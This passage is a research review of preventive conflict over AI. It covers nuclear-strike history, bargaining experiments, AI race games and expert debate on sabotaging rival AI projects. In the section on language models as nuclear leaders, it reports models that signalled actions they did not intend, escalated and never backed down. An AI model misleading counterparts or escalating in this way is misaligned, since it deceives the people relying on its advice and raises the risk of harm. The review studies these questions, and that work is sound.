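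The attacks that worked best came well before the target was close to a bomb. But in Bas and Coe's model, a state that has no deal with its rival watches the rival's programme and attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. Waiting lowers the risk of attacking unnecessarily, and early attacks are the hardest to justify under international law. But a state that waits may find the programme too widely dispersed to destroy.

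Scholars disagree about whether the 1981 raid helped. It destroyed the reactor, and France refused to assist Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. But an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the raid made Iraq much more determined to get nuclear weapons, and that Iraq was on the verge of succeeding when the 1991 war interrupted its effort. If that is right, the raid removed a visible reactor under safeguards and encouraged a secret programme in its place. Nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have moved without the raid, so the case suggests, but does not prove, that the raid sped up Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons.

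*Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) lists widely differing estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme: a few months in a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, one to two years according to the Pentagon, and decades according to Trump. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, found heavy damage across Iran's nuclear sites and no sign of renewed enrichment, according to The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. It also located most of the enriched uranium in tunnels that the strikes had not directly targeted. Iran could have lost most of its enrichment industry and still need only a modest hidden plant to turn that stockpile into material for bombs.

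The strikes made it much harder to find out. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, Iran then suspended cooperation, and the agency lost what its director general, Rafael Grossi, called its "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues in Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026) that the attacks could have made the danger greater than it would have been under full inspections. In November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026), Grossi said that the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was and that Tehran was tying the inspectors' return to a wider agreement.

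Iran also appears to have moved equipment out of reach. Ben-Yishai (2026) reports in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges entering a deeply buried site near Natanz since autumn 2025. In early November 2026, Trump was considering a strike there. It would be the third round of attacks in under 18 months, and its results would be harder to check than those of the first.

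It is less clear whether the attacks have made Iran more determined to build a bomb. In November 2026, members of its parliament debated leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A debate is weak evidence of a decision, though Iran's leaders now have an obvious reason to want a deterrent. The June 2025 strikes did not settle the dispute, since the two sides were at war again eight months later.

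The suspicion example suggests why a state can attack again after a successful strike. An attack lowers the target's capability, which should reassure the attacker. But if the attack also drives out the inspectors, the attacker has to guess how much capability is left and may prefer to strike again rather than trust its guess.

### How far the record applies to AI

The record has few cases for statistical analysis, and they are not a random sample. Some states may never have started a programme because they feared attack, as Debs and Monteiro's model would predict, and so would be missing from the data. Others may have hidden their programmes. Governments may also have considered attacks and decided against them without leaving a record, which would make restraint look rarer than it was.

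Most of the targets were much weaker than the attackers, and almost none had nuclear weapons. *Unfair Fights*, a study of rivals' nuclear programmes, finds that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state, and that rivals approaching parity are not especially prone to it. Fuhrmann's survey includes one strike on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state, in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not carry out an attack.

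A Chinese attack on an American AI project would reverse the usual pattern, because the side with less compute would be attacking the leader. An American attack on a Chinese project would be more like the historical cases, except that China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Judging by past programmes, open strikes between the two countries seem unlikely. There is much less historical evidence about covert sabotage, which might have far milder consequences for the attacker.

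The value of a delay may also differ. Delaying a decade-long nuclear programme by a few months would do little to justify a war. In AI, a few months is about the entire estimated gap between the leading American and Chinese models. But an attacker trying to close that gap would have to slow several American developers at once, because stopping only the leader might put another American company in front.

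AI projects are also a different kind of target. Data centres resemble reactors, and Iran struck commercial data centres during the 2026 war. Model weights are more like Iran's enriched uranium, which it kept in canisters about the size of a scuba tank and could move before the bombing. But uranium exists in a limited quantity that inspectors can weigh, whereas an attacker who destroyed one copy of a model's weights could not know whether it was the last.

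## Experiments with people, war games and simulated leaders

In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition at a time, such as how fast a rival's power grows or whether it can bind itself to a promise. They cannot do this with a historical case like Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor. However, the players in these experiments are mostly students bargaining over a few dollars, and they know the odds of winning far more exactly than any government does.

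### Bargaining for money while power shifts

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested Fearon's model on 72 students. In each round, one player offered the other a share of a resource worth $1. Refusing the offer started a lottery that gave the winner the whole resource in every remaining round and cost each player 20 cents. The player who received the offers had a 70% chance of winning a lottery started in the first round, but only a 30% chance of winning one started later. The game had a 30% chance of continuing after each round for half the students and a 70% chance for the other half.

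In Fearon's model, a longer future makes the declining player more willing to fight. If the game has a 70% chance of continuing, fighting in the first round is worth about $2.13 to that player. Peace is worth at most $1.56, even if the rival hands over all of the first round's resource, so the theory predicts that the declining player will refuse every first offer. If the chance is 30%, fighting is worth $0.80 and peace up to $1.07, and an offer of 73 cents should prevent a fight.

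Each group played the whole game twice. The second time, students refused 63% of first offers when the future was long and 51% when it was short. The difference was larger for offers of at least 70 cents, with 61% refused when the future was long and 35% when it was short. In a separate experiment, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) also found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important.

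The theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but its predicted refusal rates of 100% and 0% were far off. This was partly because players in the short game offered too little, 63 cents on average. The effect also depended on experience. The first time they played, the two groups refused first offers about equally often (54% and 55%). Tingley suggests that political elites, who have more practice with shifting power, might behave more as the theory predicts. But few leaders decide on a preventive war more than once, so inexperienced players may be the better guide.

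The experiment in Abbink, Dong and Huang's *Preventive Wars* (2022) is closer to the two-year example and tests the commitment problem directly. Students in Nanjing bargained over ten tokens in each of two stages. The rising player made the offers, and the declining player could accept or fight for all twenty tokens. Fighting cost each side five tokens. In the main version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second. Fighting at once was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, one more than the rising player could hand over in the first stage.

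In a second version, the declining player started with a 70% chance of winning, so fighting was worth only 9 tokens and a generous first offer could prevent a fight. A third version kept the 80% chance but made the rising player's promise about the second stage binding.

| Version | Theory predicts | Early fights, all offers | Early fights after a generous offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance falls from 80% to 30% | A fight every time | 56.6% | 46.8% (all ten first-stage tokens) |
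| Chance falls from 70% to 30% | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% (all ten first-stage tokens) |
| Chance falls from 80% to 30%, promises bind | Peace | 44.3% | 31.8% (at least 11 tokens over both stages) |

A smaller shift in power and binding promises each reduced fighting, as the theory predicts, but neither came close to ending it. In the main version, many students kept the peace when the theory predicted they would fight. By accepting ten tokens instead of fighting, they gave up only one token on average, worth about three US cents, and avoided a one-in-five chance of losing five tokens.

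In the version with binding promises, rising players promised fewer than 11 tokens in 42% of cases, and 60% of those offers led to a fight. The lesson for agreements about AI is that enforcement makes a good offer believable but doesn't ensure that the rising side will make one. Promises that didn't bind had no detectable effect on whether declining players fought, and those players were right to ignore them. Rising players who reached the second stage of the main version offered an average of less than half a token out of ten.

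Abbink and colleagues also found fewer early fights when players could chat beforehand, and when the same two players met in every game. The second result is compatible with Tingley's because the two experiments repeat different things. Abbink's pairs began a new dispute in each game, with the original balance of power restored, so each player could build a reputation. In Tingley's game, power shifted once and stayed shifted. A rivalry over a lasting lead in AI would be more like Tingley's game, while yearly negotiations over chip sales might be more like Abbink's.

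When fighting cost nine tokens instead of five, early fights almost disappeared if the rising player offered as much as possible. This fits the theory, because fighting was worth only seven tokens at that cost. The result also lends some support to the view that nuclear-armed states have room to settle, although losing nine tokens is a poor proxy for losing a city.

These players did not have to answer to voters or generals, and their decisions could not kill anyone. Tingley argues that there is no clear reason for leaders to respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students. That is reasonable as an argument about the direction of the effect, but it does not justify applying a figure such as 57% to governments.

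### Striking first out of fear

In other experiments the players have nothing to divide, and an attack brings the attacker no profit. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either could "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim lost all past earnings and most future ones, and could no longer strike back. Abbink and de Haan found that the players strongly feared pure nastiness from each other but showed none. Up to 80% of them struck, although mutual trust could make hostility much less common.

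Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to this game and ran it with 228 students in Australia. In each of 12 rounds, each player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50 and succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets. If both players had the same number, a strike ruined them both. Players who care only about money should never arm or strike in any version of this game.

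| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| One player starts ahead, and the two can trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

Most of the strikes came from a player who was ahead and could end the contest safely. When rockets were visible and the players started equal, one player gained a lead in 17 pairs. Nine of those leaders struck immediately and four more struck later. Many of these strikes look preventive, since a leader who waited risked being overtaken or had to keep buying rockets.

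Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer because the player who was ahead no longer knew that a strike would succeed. An imbalance arose in 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, and none of the players who were ahead attacked. This seems to conflict with the theory that private information causes war, but these players had no prize to divide, so nobody could gain by bluffing for a larger share. AI rivals face both effects, since uncertainty about a rival's capability could ruin a negotiation over chips and also make a government less confident that sabotage would work.

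In pairs where one player started ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a rocket apart, and seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A wide lead may have reassured the leader. But the gap was also half a rocket at the start, when nine leaders struck immediately, so part of this pattern reflects how early the strikes came.

Trade had the most encouraging effect, reducing the proportion of pairs with a strike from 70% to 27%. In each round, the two players could divide AU$7 if they agreed on the shares, and a strike ended all future trade. They asked for equal shares 89% of the time. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles an arrangement for sharing AI resources. The result supports a continuing exchange, such as rented compute, over a single transfer, because the attacker has more to lose. The protection would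 weaken if one side expected to become so capable that it no longer needed the other's chips or business.

### An AI race with people and language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 340 people who had played the same AI race game in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. In each round, two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing each other's current choice. Safe adds 1 to a company's progress and Unsafe adds 1.5. A company that plays Safe earns 1 that round if its rival also plays Safe and 0.6 if its rival plays Unsafe. A company that plays Unsafe earns 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one.

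The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company with the most progress wins 100, or the two split it if they tie. A winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finishes behind keeps its small earnings from each round and faces no such risk. The table gives a company's expected total in a race of nine rounds, the average length, if neither company ever changes its choice.

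| Choices in every round | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10% risk, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60%, each company does best by matching the other, as in the coordination problem that Abraham and colleagues describe. But companies can also mix Safe and Unsafe. Against a rival that is always Safe, playing Unsafe once wins the race and is worth about 99 even at the highest risk. Playing well therefore partly means staying slightly ahead while taking as little risk as possible.

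People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. An evolutionary model of the game predicts that Unsafe play will fall from 98% at the middle risk level to 2% at the highest, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the groups assigned to those levels. In an exploratory analysis, players' choices followed their opponent's previous move more closely than the assigned risk, though the experimenters did not control what opponents did. If developers behave the same way, visible restraint by a rival might influence them more than a higher estimate of the danger.

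The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came close to the human average, but it didn't respond to the race as people did. Pham and colleagues also sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. The models played against copies of themselves, which may explain some of this uniformity.

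A model can also play plausibly without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model outside the main comparison, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story changed its behaviour by up to 34 percentage points when the letter P stood for Safe, but made no difference when Q did. Newer models probably track the state much better, but anyone using them to predict a race would need to check that they do.

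In this race, as in most of the formal models, neither company can attack the other or offer it a share of the prize, so the race provides little evidence about preventive conflict. The danger also affects only the winner.

### Games in which teams can use force

Expert games add governments, companies and military options, but give researchers less control over the conditions. *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game that Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) describe, typically has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. The players compete for researchers, compute and data. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system. The game's developers have become more concerned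 about this over time.

The games also show conflicts of interest within a country. Companies generally end up racing each other, and they stress safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. A government then can't simply trust its own developers' assurances any more than a foreign rival's. Facilitators also reported that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. A blockade or a strike on chip plants might therefore delay progress only a little while giving the target a reason to retaliate.

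These reports show that people playing governments find a preventive attack a natural move in some circumstances. They can't be used to estimate how often real governments would attack, because they say only that players sometimes did, without giving a rate, and players don't face the consequences of a strike. A game that offers military action may also encourage teams to try it.

RAND's exercises on the arrival of AGI put participants closer to an actual policy decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an "AGI". Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought was available, which depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Participants who believed that AGI would give the first mover an advantage favoured a more aggressive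 response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures.

This fits the theory that expecting a lasting shift in power creates a motive to act early. But the participants already held their beliefs before the study, so those who preferred forceful policies may also have been more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage. The finding that their definitions differed may be more useful, because two governments could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it was the system they feared.

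### Language models as nuclear leaders

Crisis simulations cost far less to run with language models than with experts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, across seven scenarios, which included struggles over resources, fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

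No model chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models also signalled actions they did not intend to take, as the theory of private information predicts for any player that can gain by misleading a rival. Conflict escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they said. If the same happened between governments, credibility would not be enough to keep the peace, because a credible threat can frighten a rival into acting first.

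Deadlines had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three quarters of those with a limit. Payne describes one model that seemed passive until a deadline brought it close to defeat, when it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. This resembles the reasoning of a declining state that sees its last chance to act. But the scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in more than the time limit, and a model told in its instructions that time is running out may simply follow that cue.

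A larger and simpler experiment tested this kind of cue separately. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked the older model GPT-4o-mini to rate its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100. He varied seven facts in every combination across five scenarios and repeated each version 100 times, for 64,000 answers. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Describing the window of opportunity as "closing soon" instead of "stable for a year" added only about 1 point. Even in the scenario closest to preventive war, where a country under sanctions may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction, it added less than 3 points.

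Four other models answered one of the scenarios, about a war over spheres of influence. The closing window made almost no difference to three of them, but it raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score for willingness to invade by 19 points. That model's score was also lower when victory was likely, so Chupilkin suspected that it had handled the scenario poorly. Mentioning a closing window therefore does not reliably make a model aggressive. But the window was only one of seven listed facts, and a deadline that shapes a whole game could well have a stronger effect.

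Evidence also suggests that language models are poor substitutes for experts. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which models acted more aggressively than national security specialists in a crisis between the United States and China, and reacted strongly to the scenario's wording. The models' behaviour could still matter directly, because defence ministries are already exploring AI advice for crisis decisions. A model that never backs down could then influence a real leader, and its makers may not know why it behaves that way. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), in which AI players fought out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, treats the source of such escalation as an open question.

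## Expert analyses: would states attack an AI project?

States have bombed nuclear facilities to keep a rival from getting nuclear weapons, but there is no public record of a state attacking a frontier AI project for a similar reason. Analysts therefore have to judge the likelihood of an attack from theory, history and their own expectations about the technology. Before attacking, leaders would have to expect a large and lasting shift in power, see it coming in time, believe that an attack would prevent it, and think the consequences bearable. Experts disagree about all of these conditions.

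### A framework and a low estimate

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analysed three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state into preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms and kept that estimate in their revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework has four variables, which Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025), quotes from the RAND version.

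| Variable | An attack is more likely if leaders believe that | An attack is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive, durable military advantage | AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Force can stop the rival's project | Data centres are dispersed, hardened and redundant |
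| Cost of an attack | They can avoid escalation to a general war | Escalation looks hard to control |
| Inevitability of conflict | The rival will attack, or make excessive demands, once it is stronger | Leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

The fourth variable is the commitment problem from the declining state's point of view. If that state trusted its rival to make only modest demands later, it would have little reason to attack now, however fast the rival was growing.

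A low estimate makes sense if war occurs only when all four variables favor it. If the variables were independent and each had an even chance of favoring war, all four would do so only about 6% of the time. But they probably aren't independent, because a government that expects a rival's AGI to destroy it will accept greater losses and a lower chance of success. The risk may therefore be very low in most circumstances and much higher in a few.

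Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Bargaining theory suggests some reasons. A state with AGI would know what it stood to lose, while a state without it would have to act on a forecast. The monopolist might also have better means of attack. The finding in *Unfair Fights* about dominant powers and weak but rising states is consistent with this. However, the United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without attacking, so an attack to preserve an AGI monopoly may still be unlikely.

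### Would superintelligence shift power that far?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They introduced this idea as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compare it to the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that rivals' survival is at risk whether or not the leader can control its superintelligence. An uncontrolled system might threaten everyone, while a controlled one would give its owner an advantage like that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs.

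These two fears call for different remedies. A believable promise to share power would address the fear of a dominant rival, but it would not reassure a government that expected the rival to lose control of its system. That government would want the rival to slow down or prove that the system was safe, and it might attack even a rival whose intentions it trusted.

The fear of a dominant rival depends on the commitment problem. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney discusses the case in which the United States leads and China considers an attack, though the same logic would apply with the roles reversed. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it after it had gained a decisive strategic advantage. States normally keep treaties partly because breaking them brings sanctions, lost trade or hostile alliances. A state with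 a decisive advantage could ignore these penalties, so China could not rely on a promise the United States had made earlier.

Delaney adds that the winner might hold back anyway. With a decisive advantage, the United States would almost certainly win a confrontation, but winning might divert resources from very rapid economic growth, end profitable trade, and put American cities at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. Restraint could therefore serve American interests even if the United States had promised nothing. China would still have to bet its independence on the United States seeing things that way, and on a confrontation remaining very harmful to the United States as American AI improved.

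Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the bargaining model, doubts that AGI would shift power that much. He argues this in a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can destroy an invader's cities even after losing on the battlefield. To escape that threat, the leader in AI would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, because the rival has many ways to respond.

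| What AGI might make possible | Countermeasures that Fearon names |
|---|---|
| A first strike on nuclear forces | Submarines, mobile launchers, airborne or hidden bombers, buried stocks, decoys |
| A cyberattack on nuclear command systems | Isolation from outside networks, strong encryption, printed code tables |
| Interception of nearly all missiles | Missiles that change course unpredictably, decoys, larger numbers, undersea drones, weapons hidden in advance |

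A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right at nearly the same moment, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. Some obstacles have little to do with intelligence. If a general picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI without detailed information about the toss cannot predict the choice. States also adapt. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

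Fearon points to North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its arsenal now makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its enormous economy, has not been able to coerce it into giving up the bomb. If North Korea is a fair guide, explosive economic growth would not let an AI leader conquer China or the United States.

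In terms of the two-year example, Fearon expects *L*, the loss from a rival's later dominance, to stay small for nuclear powers even after AGI. His argument is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons.

His argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. AGI might help a state seize territory that its opponent didn't consider vital, and a one-sided advantage in cyberattack could matter a great deal in the short run. He has no answer to an AI that could manipulate people at will, though he finds that fanciful. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own, so his argument doesn't address the fear of an uncontrolled superintelligence. The countermeasures also take time to build, so if a new capability appeared within months, a rival might feel exposed before its decoys and isolated networks were ready.

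### When a mistaken belief is enough

Even if Fearon is right, a government could attack because it believes otherwise. Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his essay for the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual pace or effects of progress. Japan's leaders chose a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought the alternative was worse, and Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI could feel the same way.

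The more a government would lose by attacking, the stronger the belief has to be. Suppose a government thinks it would lose 5 from subjugation, on the scale where this year's compute is worth 1, and 2 from open war. With the other numbers from the two-year example, it attacks only if it thinks the chance of subjugation under a dominant rival is more than about 53%. If it would lose only 0.5 from sabotage, and sabotage works as often as war would, the threshold falls to about 5%. A government could therefore think Fearon is almost certainly right and still sabotage a rival in case he is wrong.

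Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Persuading leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may help them prepare, but it also strengthens a motive for attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is already insecure. He admits that the American government has only a small influence on how AGI is portrayed, because AI companies have strong reasons to make bold claims to investors.

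People in the United States and China currently seem fairly calm about the race. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. Delaney likewise reports that doubts about whether today's language models will lead to superintelligence are more common among influential people in China than in the United States. This scepticism reduces the motive to attack now, but it could leave China unprepared if the doubters are wrong, and a sudden change of mind might then be more dangerous than steady concern.

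### Would a rival see the shift in time?

A preventive attack has to come after the threat is clear enough to justify it and before the rival is too strong to stop. Delaney thinks China would probably have such a window. He expects capabilities to grow over months or years once AI systems do most AI research, and he thinks American developers are unlikely to keep their technical progress secret from Chinese intelligence. If growth were faster, China might notice too late, and if it were slower, China could probably keep up and would have no need to attack. MAIM therefore applies best to intermediate rates of growth.

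Even within that range, it would be hard to say which step justified an attack, because a developer can add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a distinct event. Mazarr, Mueller and another RAND colleague warned in an earlier essay that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Delaney replies that vague limits can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A state could also start with mild sabotage to show where its limits lay, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

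Kreps, a political scientist, and Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disagree about whether a long or short approach to AGI is more dangerous. Kreps fears a long period in which governments know that something transformative is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. Faster progress would shorten this period, if governments could follow that progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar indicators. She also thinks AGI could help leaders simulate a crisis and see how a rival might misread their actions.

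Brundage sees the speed of AI progress itself as the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The strategic situation could then change within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines, doctrines and habits of negotiation. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information. Brundage calls this a pre-emptive war, though it is preventive by his own definition.

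He uses evidence from companies to support his claim that speed leads to carelessness. External tests of new models now last from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier some companies held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. This is good evidence that competition affects safety, but weaker evidence about whether governments would attack, since companies can cut corners without anyone considering war.

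The dispute depends on whether shortening the ambiguous period would raise the yearly risk of attack enough to outweigh the shorter exposure. If the risk were 2% a year, for example, it would add up to 33% over twenty years but only 8% over four. If the faster pace pushed the yearly risk above about 10%, however, the four-year total would exceed 33%. Neither essay estimates these rates.

Kreps also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away and assumes moderate transparency, while Brundage expects a rush in which companies and states have less reason to be open. Kreps concedes that a state that disclosed its progress unilaterally could fall behind a secretive rival. A further difficulty for her is that, in the models of hidden capability, evidence that a rival has almost finished can provoke an attack. Transparency would help most if it began well before either side was close to AGI, but a fast race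 might leave little time for that. Progress since 2025 has been much closer to Brundage's expectations than to Kreps's.

### Would an attack work?

Slowing a rival's whole AI effort would require a very large attack. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about the other side's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might also be able to block the attack.

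Delaney is less sure. The leader might move to underground data centres or spread its training across many sites, but most compute is now in large facilities that are relatively easy to damage. Moving it would take time and money, which might give the attacker some of the delay it wanted even if its sabotage failed. An attacker could also gain if the leader merely suspected tampering, because a government that didn't trust its own models would hesitate to use them for military purposes.

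A developer can protect its model weights by keeping spare copies, but it still needs a lot of compute to run many copies of the model or to train the next one. An attack on compute could therefore slow a project even if every copy of the weights survived. The length of the delay would depend on how much computing capacity the developer could take over from other uses, and American cloud companies have a lot of it.

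China might also do better to copy the leader than to attack it. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what they could, and rely on using the technology more effectively. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Brundage cites RAND's finding that leading companies are years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers, which makes a strategy of theft more plausible. Sabotage would interrupt the progress that China hoped to steal. However, Delaney points out that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even if it had the same models.

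### Would the cost be bearable?

Delaney expects China to be much less willing to use more violent methods. A large missile attack on American data centres would be impossible to disguise and could lead to nuclear war. A cyberattack would be easier to deny and closer to what states already do to each other, but it might achieve less. The attacker would have to find a method that could do significant damage without provoking severe retaliation.

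Mueller thinks the milder attacks are particularly hard to deter. Defences usually deter by making success unlikely, but a state that loses almost nothing by trying may attack even with a tiny chance of success. Threats of retaliation don't help much if the attacker expects to stay hidden. Retaliation in kind may also be too weak, because a state that is losing the race might welcome damage to both sides' AI projects. He therefore thinks it is valuable under almost any strategy to be able to trace attacks to their source.

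Delaney thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks it about 60% likely to carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it carries out such attacks, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these three probabilities gives roughly 25% for the MAIM forecast that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone.

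The same figures imply about a 42% chance that China will expect disempowerment and carry out a serious attack, and about a 17% chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down. These numbers don't directly contradict the low estimate from Burdette and Demelash, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and sabotage as attacks, and these need not lead to war. But they still suggest a much more violent rivalry than most readers would infer from "low".

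Delaney's figures are one researcher's judgements, and the second seems high. He requires a delay of at least six months, which small covert operations might not achieve, and the operations most likely to achieve it carry the greatest risk of war. He also notes that China will be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Past attacks on nuclear programmes offer little support for a probability as high as 60%, since almost none of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But none of those attackers expected to lose nearly all its power to a rival with superintelligence.

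### Alternatives to threats of sabotage

Supporters of MAIM want to make the threat of sabotage more stable, while its critics want to reduce the motive for sabotage. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because each side could always retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides stay ready to strike first if the other crosses a threshold that neither can define.

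Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps. An AI might transform software years before it changed manufacturing or military operations, so no single moment would give one state complete dominance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its data centres and the rest of society better able to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents.

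The promise is the weakest part of this plan, and Mazarr acknowledges that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. A state that feared subjugation would have a strong reason to break its promise. Resilience is more dependable because it works whatever the other side intends. Mazarr's case also depends heavily on gradual progress. He accepts that a single profound threshold could change both sides' calculations, but he thinks such a threshold is unlikely.

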